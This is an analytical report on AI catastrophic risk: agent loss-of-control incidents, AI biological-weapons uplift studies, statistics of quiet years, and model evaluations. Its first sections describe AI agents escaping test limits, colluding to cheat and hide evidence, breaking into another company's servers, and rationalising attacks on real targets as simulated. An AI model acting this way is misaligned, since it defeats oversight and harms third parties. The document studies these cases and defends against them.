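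The UN definition is harder to apply. If any one of the three failures is enough, OpenAI lost control for more than a week, because its agents had escaped the limits it set and it did not know what they were doing. If all three are required, it did not lose control, because it could still stop them. The word "reliably" adds to the difficulty, because OpenAI's repairs of early July had held for about a day. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, presents the incident as a warning of one possible route to a loss of control, not as a loss of control itself.

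Under the Observatory's description, an agent that deletes a file after its user told it not to could count as a loss-of-control incident. This is useful for tracking how often AI systems disobey, but a headline about 1,600 such incidents may make readers think of the catastrophe that some experts fear. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites the commentator Samuel Hammond's distinction between AI that misbehaves, as OpenAI's agents did, and a "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that standard, there are many recorded cases of misbehaviour, and severe loss of control remains an uncertain risk.

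### Misaligned agents or poor security

The UN panel considers the incident important because, according to Bengio, a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel's brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes misalignment from incompetence. Greater capability usually reduces errors caused by a lack of knowledge, but it may make a system with the wrong goal more harmful, because the system gets better at reaching that goal. The panel considers OpenAI's agents misaligned because they worked together to cheat and to hide the evidence, which no developer had asked for.

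Several security specialists and commentators focused on the failures around the agents. Recorded Future calls the incident a governance failure in its title and points out that the techniques were largely familiar from attacks by people. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security threats, finds the lessons "older than the headline", such as isolating any system that runs untrusted code and watching credentials. It considers the attacker's speed and autonomy new. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, argues that the problem lay more in the systems than in the models' alignment, and would rather read about it in the dry style of an air crash report. Saxe, an outside expert whom Scientific American interviewed, thinks better planning could have limited the breach, but he also expects people to see it as a turning point,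 because models have become powerful enough for a failed test to damage real systems.

The two readings overlap considerably. The UN panel's own "default interpretation" is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and nobody disputes that the agents set out to cheat. The readings differ on what would happen if developers fixed the security flaws. If poor security is the main cause, incidents should become rare once tests are properly isolated, whichever model is under test. If misalignment is the main cause, agents should keep finding new gaps, some models should do so much more often than others in the same environment, and more capable models should do more damage unless training improves.

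Researchers can test part of this by keeping the environment the same and changing the model. Anthropic did so after the British test by replaying Mythos 5's run from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Poor test design cannot explain a gap that large, because every model faced the same design. But the replays began from one point in one run. AISI's own study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), found the problem especially prominent in Mythos 5 but saw similar results in models from other companies.

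The opposite experiment is to keep the model and fix the environment by setting clear limits and making the tasks solvable. The evidence so far is mixed but leans against better engineering being most of the solution. AISI had misconfigured some of its tasks so that the agent had reason to conclude that no legitimate solution existed, and had not instructed it against deceiving people. But in some of AISI's runs, the agent went beyond the test even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in simulated situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. At OpenAI, the agents that joined the attack recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

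When OpenAI made its repairs in early July, it accidentally ran a version of the same experiment. The agents found another way out almost immediately, which seems to favour misalignment as the explanation. But OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could still use the message board and reach the internet. The model may therefore have learned the behaviour partly because of the security flaw, in which case the two explanations overlap.

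Other cases fit the engineering explanation better. Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models reached real systems during tests by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model that acts on a false statement about its surroundings is weaker evidence of misalignment than one that recognises a limit and crosses it. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned its test records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. Anthropic found no others as severe. Claude could have missed some, but a search of complete records is a much better guide to how rare an event is than a collection of posts on X.

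The agents' stated reasoning is of limited help in explaining their behaviour. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. That could be a sincere error caused by the artificial setting, or a justification for an attack it would have made anyway. This ambiguity will recur because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

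Neither incident provides much evidence about whether agents would resist being shut down, which matters most for the strict definition of loss of control. OpenAI and AISI ended the runs quickly once they decided to. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud systems was in a mode that only simulates the result. He concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Researchers could test resistance directly by interrupting agents partway through a task in an isolated environment and recording whether they comply, hide or try to keep running.

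It is also unclear whether such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Tommy Shaffer-Shane of the Centre for Long Term Resilience disagrees with the common view that misaligned behaviour happens only in tests. An independent body would need logs from deployed agents to settle the matter, including the number of tasks that went normally. The UN panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

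## Biological weapons: a risk judged from laboratory evidence

By December 2026, nobody had publicly attributed a mass-casualty biological attack, or a serious attempt at one, to help from AI. People who worry about loss of control can point to the breach of Hugging Face, where outsiders read the agents' messages and traced their actions. But the concern about biological weapons rests mostly on experiments that test how much AI knows about dangerous biology and how much it helps novices.

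### The nearest cases

In November 2025 Indian police stopped three men who then confessed to planning an attack with ricin, a poison. According to Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat ATS foils Hyderabad doctor’s bio-terror plot disguised as business trip*, their phones held detailed instructions from Pakistan, so other people had supplied the know-how.

AI does appear in another Indian case, but that one involved explosives. *AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that, according to investigators, suspects linked to al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to get instructions for rockets and explosive mixtures before a deadly vehicle bombing in Delhi. It says the misuse "directly contributed" to the blast. But most of the help it describes concerned rockets and drones, and the bomb was in a vehicle, so it is hard to tell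 how much the chatbot mattered.

Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes ChatGPT users who asked in early 2026 how to spread germs through the air or defeat a vaccine, and got instructions. Another user received detailed instructions for making ricin and wrote something about killing their parents. OpenAI banned the accounts without alerting the authorities, and no US federal law required it to alert them. Users made similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok, and people familiar with those requests could not say whether the users wanted weapons or were testing the chatbots.

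The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes five cases of scientists using Claude for work that could support a weapons programme. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) opens by referring to "efforts by bad actors". Anthropic more cautiously called the users working scientists and did not assert that they intended harm, since the same research could lead to vaccines or medicines.

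In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous requests, had confined the researcher to its weakest models, and Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. In another, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to draft an entire grant application for research on a dangerous family of viruses in about an hour. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It took the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want access to its models and get round its controls, but said it did not take them as evidence of an imminent threat.

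### Knowledge tests and planning exercises

The concern started with models' knowledge. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory work with viruses. Scientists answered questions in their own specialities to provide a human comparison. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that within a year Claude went from scoring below these experts to comfortably above them. But such a test doesn't measure how much a model could help a beginner. That requires a study of uplift, the improvement AI gives a person at a task.

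In 2023, researchers found no statistically significant difference between plans for biological attacks that people had written with AI and plans that others had written with only the internet. Anthropic later ran controlled trials with a similar design, giving participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. They gave much higher scores to the group with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, and found substantially fewer critical failures in its plans. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it accepts that written plans are an imperfect proxy for a real attempt. Still, internet access is the right baseline for judging marginal risk.

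*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the same comparison on eight sets of biology tasks done at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 2.63 to 6.87, so there is little doubt that the gain was large. Four of the sets also had scores from experts using the internet, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of those sets. But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

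### 153 novices in a laboratory

Until 2025, there was little evidence from hands-on laboratory work. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but a pilot with eight people could have detected only a very large effect. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude.

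*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund it, and Anthropic had said it was co-sponsoring such a study through the Forum. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

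For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours a day in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received safety training, a list of goals and an inventory of materials, but no protocols and no help from staff. The five tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

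| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25, p = 0.059 |
| Growing human cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 1.28, p = 0.025 |

The ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large in AI's favour if AI made no difference. The bottom row, which appears to show the best evidence of a gain, leaves out the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the remaining groups are alike. The researchers also compared several outcomes, so one low p-value is not surprising.

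So few people finished the core tasks that the main result is largely inconclusive. The data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances of success by three-quarters or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial would have missed a true doubling of the odds about two times in three.

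They then ran analyses that they had not planned in advance. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If that ratio applies to the 6.6% who succeeded with the internet alone, about 9 novices in 100 would succeed with AI instead of 7, though the true number could be anywhere from 5 to 16. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. These results suggest a modest gain, and the models of mid-2025 probably didn't triple a novice's chances at tasks like these.

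### Why a gain on paper may not reach the bench

Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain in correct answers, while Hong and colleagues found a 1.4-fold gain in successful physical work. The two studies measured different things, but the gap between the gains is large, and the laboratory trial suggests some reasons for it.

Experts write the questions in biology tests in technical language, and they can often spot a wrong answer from a model. A novice may not know that an answer is wrong or what to ask next. In the trial, models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI placed their first orders for materials sooner than the others but ordered the correct materials at about the same rate.

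Novices also left much of the models' ability unused. In the trial, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although photographs are an obvious way to ask what went wrong with an experiment. This part of the gap could close as people get better at using AI, or as AI takes less skill to use. However, the heaviest users were no more successful at growing cells than the lightest.

Tacit knowledge is the skill that people pick up by doing and watching, and written instructions rarely capture it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it helped them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Yet tacit knowledge was a weaker barrier than many had assumed. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, far more than the researchers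 had expected, though nearly everyone failed at the harder tasks.

An attacker would also face problems that the trial left out. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Someone acting alone would have to obtain the materials, set up a workplace and carry out the whole sequence without attracting attention. Anthropic argues that these material barriers have weakened because synthetic DNA has become cheaper and standard kits and equipment are easy to buy. People can also outsource parts of the laboratory work, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation.

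Very few people want to cause mass death, and those who do would have to stay committed through months of failure. About one in six of the trial's participants dropped out or fell short on attendance, even though they were paid an hourly wage and a completion bonus. A determined attacker might persist longer than a student, but no one would be paying for their time or mistakes.

State programmes differ in that they already have laboratories, trained staff and a purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. AI could still speed up their work or replace a rare specialist, and a trial of undergraduates can't measure either effect.

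### What "cannot rule out" means

Developers had to act before the laboratory trial was over. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections against help with weapons. The company explained that, because of the model's better test results, it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can act on a computer. The company wrote in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but would treat the model as if it could. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies released models that year with extra safeguards for the same reason.

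"Cannot rule out" describes the limits of the tests. As long as a model fails basic questions about virology, its developer can argue that it won't teach anyone virology. Once the model passes, the developer can no longer make that argument, but a high score doesn't prove that a novice could do the work. The phrase therefore implies no particular probability that the model helps, let alone that someone will attack.

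The verdict also depends on how much help counts as meaningful. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate suggests that AI is unlikely to triple success at a typical task but could double it. A developer that considered a doubling meaningful could not rule out meaningful help on that evidence. A developer that had done far worse research could not rule it out either, because a weak test rules out very little. Readers therefore need to see the tests as well as the verdict.

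By 2026 Anthropic was making stronger claims. In its safety documents, it distinguishes between a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon and one that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In June it treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons. It judged that the model fell short on new ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In July it treated Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons but not new ones. In September it said outright that Mythos 5.1 could help with known weapons, and again placed the model below the level for new ones, with some uncertainty.

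The open question had therefore moved from novices to experts. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4, the model that had prompted the precautions of 2025, had been "well below the threshold" for meaningfully assisting a sophisticated user. This does not contradict the earlier decision, which was about people with basic training.

Anthropic released Fable 5, its most capable model on general release in July, with a filter that passed almost all biology questions to a weaker model. In August Anthropic narrowed the filter and reported about 85% fewer of these diversions in its own testing, although Fable 5 still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design. These limits hinder legitimate biologists, some of whom worry that restrictions will slow the discovery of medicines.

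The public evidence on OpenAI's 2026 models is less detailed. TokenFeed's *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant was the first fast model OpenAI rated "High" for biology and chemistry, the same level it had given ChatGPT agent as a precaution.

A judgement that a model falls short can also rest on thin evidence. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, points out that Anthropic relied mostly on experts probing the model for expert-level ideas and advice. There may have been fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few, the outcome could depend on which experts Anthropic chose and how skilled they were at getting answers out of the model.

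### Public information and scarce materials

A sceptic can accept all these results and still think the risk from AI is small. Chatbots learned their biology from papers, textbooks and websites that anyone can read. Attackers need materials, equipment and months of skilled work, and these are what stop them. A chatbot provides none of them. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people had a stocked laboratory, eight weeks and the best models of the day, and AI made no clear difference to whether they finished.

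The companies themselves have used part of this argument. In April 2026 the New York Times reported that biosecurity experts had obtained detailed advice from chatbots on turning germs into weapons. According to SFist, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. In August Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Fable 5 was a newer model, so Anthropic may have been right both times, but if so, the sceptical argument had weakened within months.

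The claim that the information was already public is the weaker half of the argument. The control groups in these studies had internet access, so any gain over them is a gain over public information. AI can sort good sources from bad and, unlike a website, answer follow-up questions about a particular problem. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested one chatbot, told the New York Times that it had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". His experience is weaker evidence about novices, though, because he could tell a good answer from a bad one.

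The argument that people are limited by materials and skill is stronger, at least for beginners. The laboratory trial does not suggest that the AI of mid-2025 could take many untrained people through the whole process, and it left out some of the hardest parts. But Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them were improving.

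The same argument is much weaker for trained scientists. The researcher in Anthropic's bird flu case probably belonged to a group with physical access to the virus, and people in that position are more likely to be short of expertise and time. But AI may add little for them too, because many could do the work without it. Repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models, more participants and some trained biologists would be more informative than another written test.

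## What an absence of recorded harm says about likelihood

By December 2026, three years had passed since the Bletchley summit without a recorded AI catastrophe on the scale that governments feared. For rare events, an absence like this is often only very slight evidence that the event is unlikely. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could design ever better machines. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that after sixty years without any sign of one, we should make "a Bayesian update toward skepticism". A Bayesian update is a shift in confidence towards whichever hypothesis better predicted the evidence, and its size can be calculated.

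### The arithmetic of quiet years

Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability, p, every year, and that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. The chance of a year without one is 1 − p, so the chance of n such years in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often take the largest p reasonably compatible with the record to be the value at which a run that long would happen only 5% of the time. For three years, (1 − p)^3 = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 63%. For thirty years, the upper bound is about 9.5%.

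Medicine has a shortcut for the same calculation. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons who had not seen a complication in n patients to take 3/n as the maximum risk. The shortcut works when n is above 30. For three years without recorded harm, it gives a maximum annual risk of 100%, which is uninformative.

The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the risk, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that its pessimism compounds when people combine several such figures. For a best guess, a common choice is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without. After three years without an event, this gives one event in five years, or 20%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting assumption, adds half a year of each kind and gives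 0.5 events in four years, or 12.5%.

Both assumptions are meant to be neutral, but they put the chance of a catastrophe at 50% before the first year begins, and a three-year record is too short to correct that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper from 2002, points out that supposedly neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting advice, and recommends using all the available information instead. For a biological attack, that would include how many people have tried one and what stopped them.

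Suppose the disagreement is between a 2% and a 0.01% yearly risk of catastrophe, and the two seem equally credible at first. Three years without a catastrophe had a 94.1% chance under the higher risk (0.98^3) and a 99.97% chance under the lower, so observing them reduces confidence in the higher risk only from 50% to 48.5% (94.1 / (94.1 + 99.97)). People who disagreed at the start would still disagree, since someone who was 90% sure of the higher risk would now be 89.4% sure, and someone who gave it 10% would now give it 9.5%. Over a decade, the higher risk means about an 18% chance of catastrophe and the lower one about 0.1%.

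| Quiet years | Upper bound on yearly risk | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior | Confidence in the 2% risk, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 20% | 12.5% | 48.5% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 35.4% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 23.0% |

Years without recorded harm are strong evidence against predictions of a high yearly risk. If the yearly risk were either 50% or 0.01%, three such years would reduce confidence in the 50% figure from one half to about 11%.

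### Which years count

If all of El Louadi's sixty years count, he is right that they justify a real shift, from 50% to 23% in this example. But the computers of 1965 could not have taken over anything, so most of those years provide no evidence against a takeover. His better argument is that a runaway process should give early signs. When he wrote in November 2025, progress was still smoothly following the computing power companies bought, and people, not models, had come up with every major new design. However, he also listed "strategic misalignment" among the things nobody had observed. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents worked together to cheat on a test and hide the evidence.

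The same problem affects the last three years, because the AI of 2023 was much less capable than the AI of 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) replaces the constant yearly probability with a hazard, the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they haven't yet. This hazard rises with capability. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and triples every year. The chance of three years without a loss of control is then 98.7%, almost the same as if there were no risk, but the risk would be 2.7% in the fourth year and 8.1% in the fifth. The hazard could also fall, since what researchers learn about safety now can protect later, stronger models.

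A period without recorded harm can end quickly. No cyberattacks carried out by AI itself, even in part, were recorded before 2025, but dozens had been recorded by late 2026.

Attackers also break the assumption that years are independent. Unlike a volcano, an attacker can wait until a model is good enough or a safeguard fails, and others can then copy the method. Several attacks could therefore come close together after several years without any. Defenders learn too, so a failed attack may make the next one harder.

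The record may also be incomplete. People would notice an outbreak that killed thousands, but they might not learn that it was deliberate or that AI had helped. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or a market. If investigators would recognise only half of all AI-assisted attacks, thirty years without a recorded one would be compatible with a yearly risk of up to 19%, compared with 9.5% if they would recognise every attack. Interviews can reveal uses of AI that nobody had reported. In a study published in July 2026, Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, and learned that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, though not for weapons of mass destruction.

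### Years, releases or users

The same record can be counted in units other than years. Suppose developers released 100 frontier models in those three years and none led to a catastrophe. The upper bound is then about 3% per release. If a billion people used AI over the same period, the upper bound is about three in a billion per user. The per-user figure sounds far more reassuring than 63% a year, but it describes the same record. At the same pace, AI would have a third of a billion users next year, and the per-user upper bound would then imply an average of one catastrophe, or a 63% chance of at least one.

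The choice of unit matters when the pace of releases changes. If developers released 100 models next year instead of about 33, the bound for that year would be 95% when counting by release but still 63% when counting by year. Neither unit is right in general. For a biological attack, the natural unit is a serious attempt by someone with access to AI. For loss of control, it is probably a task that a capable agent carries out with few restrictions, and there is no public count of such tasks.

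Measuring incidents per unit of use can also hide a growing danger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on how insurers could cover AI agents, measures use by figures such as the number of messages people send and the amount companies spend on AI. The incident rate by use appears to be falling, while the largest possible loss from a single incident appears to be rising. A long record of small losses could then be a very poor guide to the expected loss, most of which might come from a few events that haven't happened yet.

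### When a quiet record is strong evidence

An absence of recorded harm is strong evidence that harm is unlikely when many attempts would be expected and a success would be seen. Suppose experts are evenly split over whether AI gives an attacker a 5% or a 0.1% chance of success. A hundred known attempts, all failures, would reduce confidence in the 5% figure from 50% to less than 1%. Three failures would reduce it only to 46%.

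For an absence of recorded harm to suggest a low likelihood, the attempts must also have been aimed at that harm. None of the 289 attacks in the tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* caused an infrastructure collapse, which by the 3/n rule suggests a risk of at most about 1% per attack. But many of those attackers wanted money or data and had no reason to disable a power grid.

The sceptics' best evidence comes from terrorism, where well-resourced groups have tried to cause mass casualties and the results are known. The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen reviews this history in CTC Sentinel (2026). The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, but its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and a large territory to tax, but made only weak mustard gas. The anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI attributed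 to Bruce Ivins, a leading US biological weapons researcher, killed five people. By contrast, a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016.

This history supports a low base rate for mass-casualty attacks with chemical or biological weapons. Bergen thinks that knowing it might have made US officials more sceptical of the threat after 2001, when their fear that Iraq would pass such weapons to terrorists helped lead to a disastrous war. But nearly all of the attempts in this history happened before capable chatbots existed. They show how often attackers failed without AI, while the dispute is about how much AI changes that. There is no publicly known serious attempt at a mass-casualty biological attack using AI, so there is no record of how often such attempts fail. Bergen believes that AI and synthetic biology may lower the barriers, and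 he quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's warning against a tendency to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

Sceptics also argue that very few people attempt biological attacks. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim says that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera asked biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience why biological attacks are rare. They named nine factors, and she came away more reassured than the headlines would suggest. AI's effect depends largely on why attempts are rare. If few people want to cause mass death by disease, AI will do little to change that. If attackers choose guns and vehicles because those are easier, better technical help could increase both the number of attempts and their success rate.

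### Electricity or a new species

A base rate has to come from a class of comparable cases, and the difficulty of choosing that class is known as the reference-class problem. The problem is mild for insurers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data an insurer uses, which is good enough for selling insurance. They argue that there is no suitable class for human extinction caused by AI.

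Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected cases that might resemble the arrival of AI more capable than people and used them to estimate the chance of human extinction over fifty years. He calls the exercise rough.

| Comparison class | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a much more capable species arrived | 0–67% | 6.69% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61–6.33% | 3.94% |
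| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0–0.056% | 0.00539% |

The figures in the row for inventions are also inferred from zero events, since no invention has ended humanity. Freitas-Groff started from the Jeffreys prior and counted both single inventions and broad categories of invention. Counting about 81 cases gives the lowest figure, and counting about 7 gives the highest.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour a different comparison for AI's effects in general. Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology* (2025) summarises their view as AI being "akin to electricity" and quotes their objection to treating it as "akin to a separate species". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect the economic and social effects to take decades and people and organisations to stay mostly in control.

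Each comparison leaves out something important. The species that people wiped out had not built or tested people, or kept a way to shut them down. Electricity has never pursued a goal, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers to pursue one that nobody had given them. The electricity comparison is also weaker for deliberate misuse, because workplaces take years to adapt to a new technology but, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, attackers don't have to wait. Kapoor and Narayanan also describe how terrorism spread after the invention of dynamite, so even a normal technology can have a troubling base rate of harm.

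People call this exchange of rival comparisons "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff thinks it is still useful because it shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. His own estimates of extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes. With a range that wide, the estimate depends mostly on the choice of class. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* finds that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. Anyone estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe is judging a single case, unlike Knight's fire insurer, who made many predictions.

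Large asteroid impacts are rare, but scientists can estimate their frequency from thousands of small ones because the same physics governs both. Nobody has shown that AI incidents follow a comparable rule. Freitas-Groff tried extrapolating from existing incidents to human extinction and called the fit tenuous and poor.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Nobody could ever find human extinction in the historical record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this makes the past look safer than it was. They imagine a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in some period and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have an eruption, and people survive in 5 of those. People also survive in the 50 worlds without an eruption, so 5 of the 55 worlds that still have people have an eruption in their past. Survivors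 who took that 1 in 11 as the probability of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, raised the same worry about events that could destroy whole planets, and proposed a way to bound their frequency that avoids this bias.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence. In the example, 55% of worlds survive one period, but only about 0.25% survive ten. People still alive after ten periods should therefore suspect that their world is much safer than those figures imply. Thomas calculates that, over a long record, this evidence cancels out the anthropic shadow, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the risk. He adds that a Martian who would have been around to see humanity die out would take our long survival as a sign of low risk, and he sees no reason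 for people with the same facts to conclude otherwise. He expects some philosophers to dispute how he treats the evidence of one's own existence.

The dispute makes little practical difference for AI, because a biological attack that killed thousands would leave plenty of witnesses, and so would most losses of control. The record is also too short for the correction to matter much. In the earlier example, someone who sided with Ćirković and colleagues and ignored the three quiet years would raise their estimate from 48.5% back to 50%.

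## What model tests say about real-world danger

Because the record of harm is short, developers and governments judge uncertain risks mainly by testing the models. Before a release, a developer typically runs many tests and publishes the results in a system card, which describes what the model can do and how it behaved. Predicting real-world harm from these results takes several inferences, and any of them can be wrong.

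### From a score to a harm

A model may score highly on a hacking test because it can hack, or because it met similar problems in training or found a loophole in the scoring. A low score is ambiguous too, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or too few attempts.

A model's capabilities cause harm only when someone or something uses them. In misuse, a person supplies the motive, while loss of control depends on the model's own propensity for harmful behaviour. Testers have to measure propensity separately from capability because one can rise while the other falls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra, launched in September, as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. But in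 simulated office work, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol.

In those tests the models had no instructions about when to ask for approval. With such instructions, which are included by default for users, Sol's rate fell to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%. The instructions more than halved one model's rate but had little effect on the other's, so testers have to measure safeguards again for each new model.

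The opportunity for harm depends partly on how many attacks are attempted. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in web pages or files that an AI agent reads. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If each attempt independently had the same 0.21% chance of working, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

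An attack may do no harm if the target is alert. In the British test of July 2026, agents had the capability, propensity and opportunity to attack, but a reviewer refused their malicious code. No test of the models could have predicted that refusal. Estimation errors also multiply. An analyst who knew each of the five factors (capability, propensity, opportunity, safeguards and the target's response) only to within a factor of two could overestimate or underestimate the danger by a factor of 32.

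### When scores overstate ability

Pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict how a system will behave in real use, a problem called the evaluation gap. Part of the gap is reassuring, because models often do worse in practice than their scores suggest.

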